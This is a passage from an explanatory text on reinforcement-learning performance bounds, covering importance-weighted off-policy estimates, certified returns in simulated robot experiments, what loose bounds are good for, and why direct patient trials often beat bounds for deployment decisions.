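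A second weakness appears when the trajectories come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. The estimate then uses importance weights, and one late action can change the weight of a whole trajectory. The proof still assumes that a transition's influence shrinks with γ, by requiring the weighted rewards to stay within the original range. Clipping large weights keeps the lower bound valid because it can only reduce the estimate. The implementation instead uses normalised weights, which can exceed the true weights.

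In experiments on four simulated robots, the algorithm recalculated the bound every 20,000 steps and used it to guide training. The certified return rose as the policies improved, and performance stayed competitive with the same algorithm without certificates. The certificate covers new episodes in the same simulator but not on a physical robot.

### What the bounds are good for

A bound of 151 on a loss of at most 10 can't justify using a policy, but such bounds can still help identify which conditions matter. Jiang and Xie observe that an analysis with unlimited data would show importance sampling converging to the right answer but would hide the factor C_A^H, which appears in the finite-sample bound. That factor gives a hospital reason to randomise a little, record the probabilities and prefer short decision sequences. Lower bounds also help identify conditions. Foster and colleagues'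 example shows that realizability and coverage alone are not enough, so nobody needs to look for a method that relies only on them.

Bounds can also be used to compare algorithms, but this is riskier because a smaller upper bound may only reflect a better proof. The results of Laidlaw and colleagues give some idea of how reliable such comparisons are. The bound based on planning ahead was very loose but ranked the problems by difficulty fairly well, while the much tighter bound based on counting states ranked them poorly. A loose bound can therefore help identify which problems are hard, but only experiments show which bounds do this.

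Deciding whether to deploy a policy usually takes less data if the policy is tested directly than if the decision relies on a bound. A trial that gives the frozen policy to 1,000 new patients estimates its average return to within about 4% of the range of possible returns, whatever C is and whether or not F is complete.
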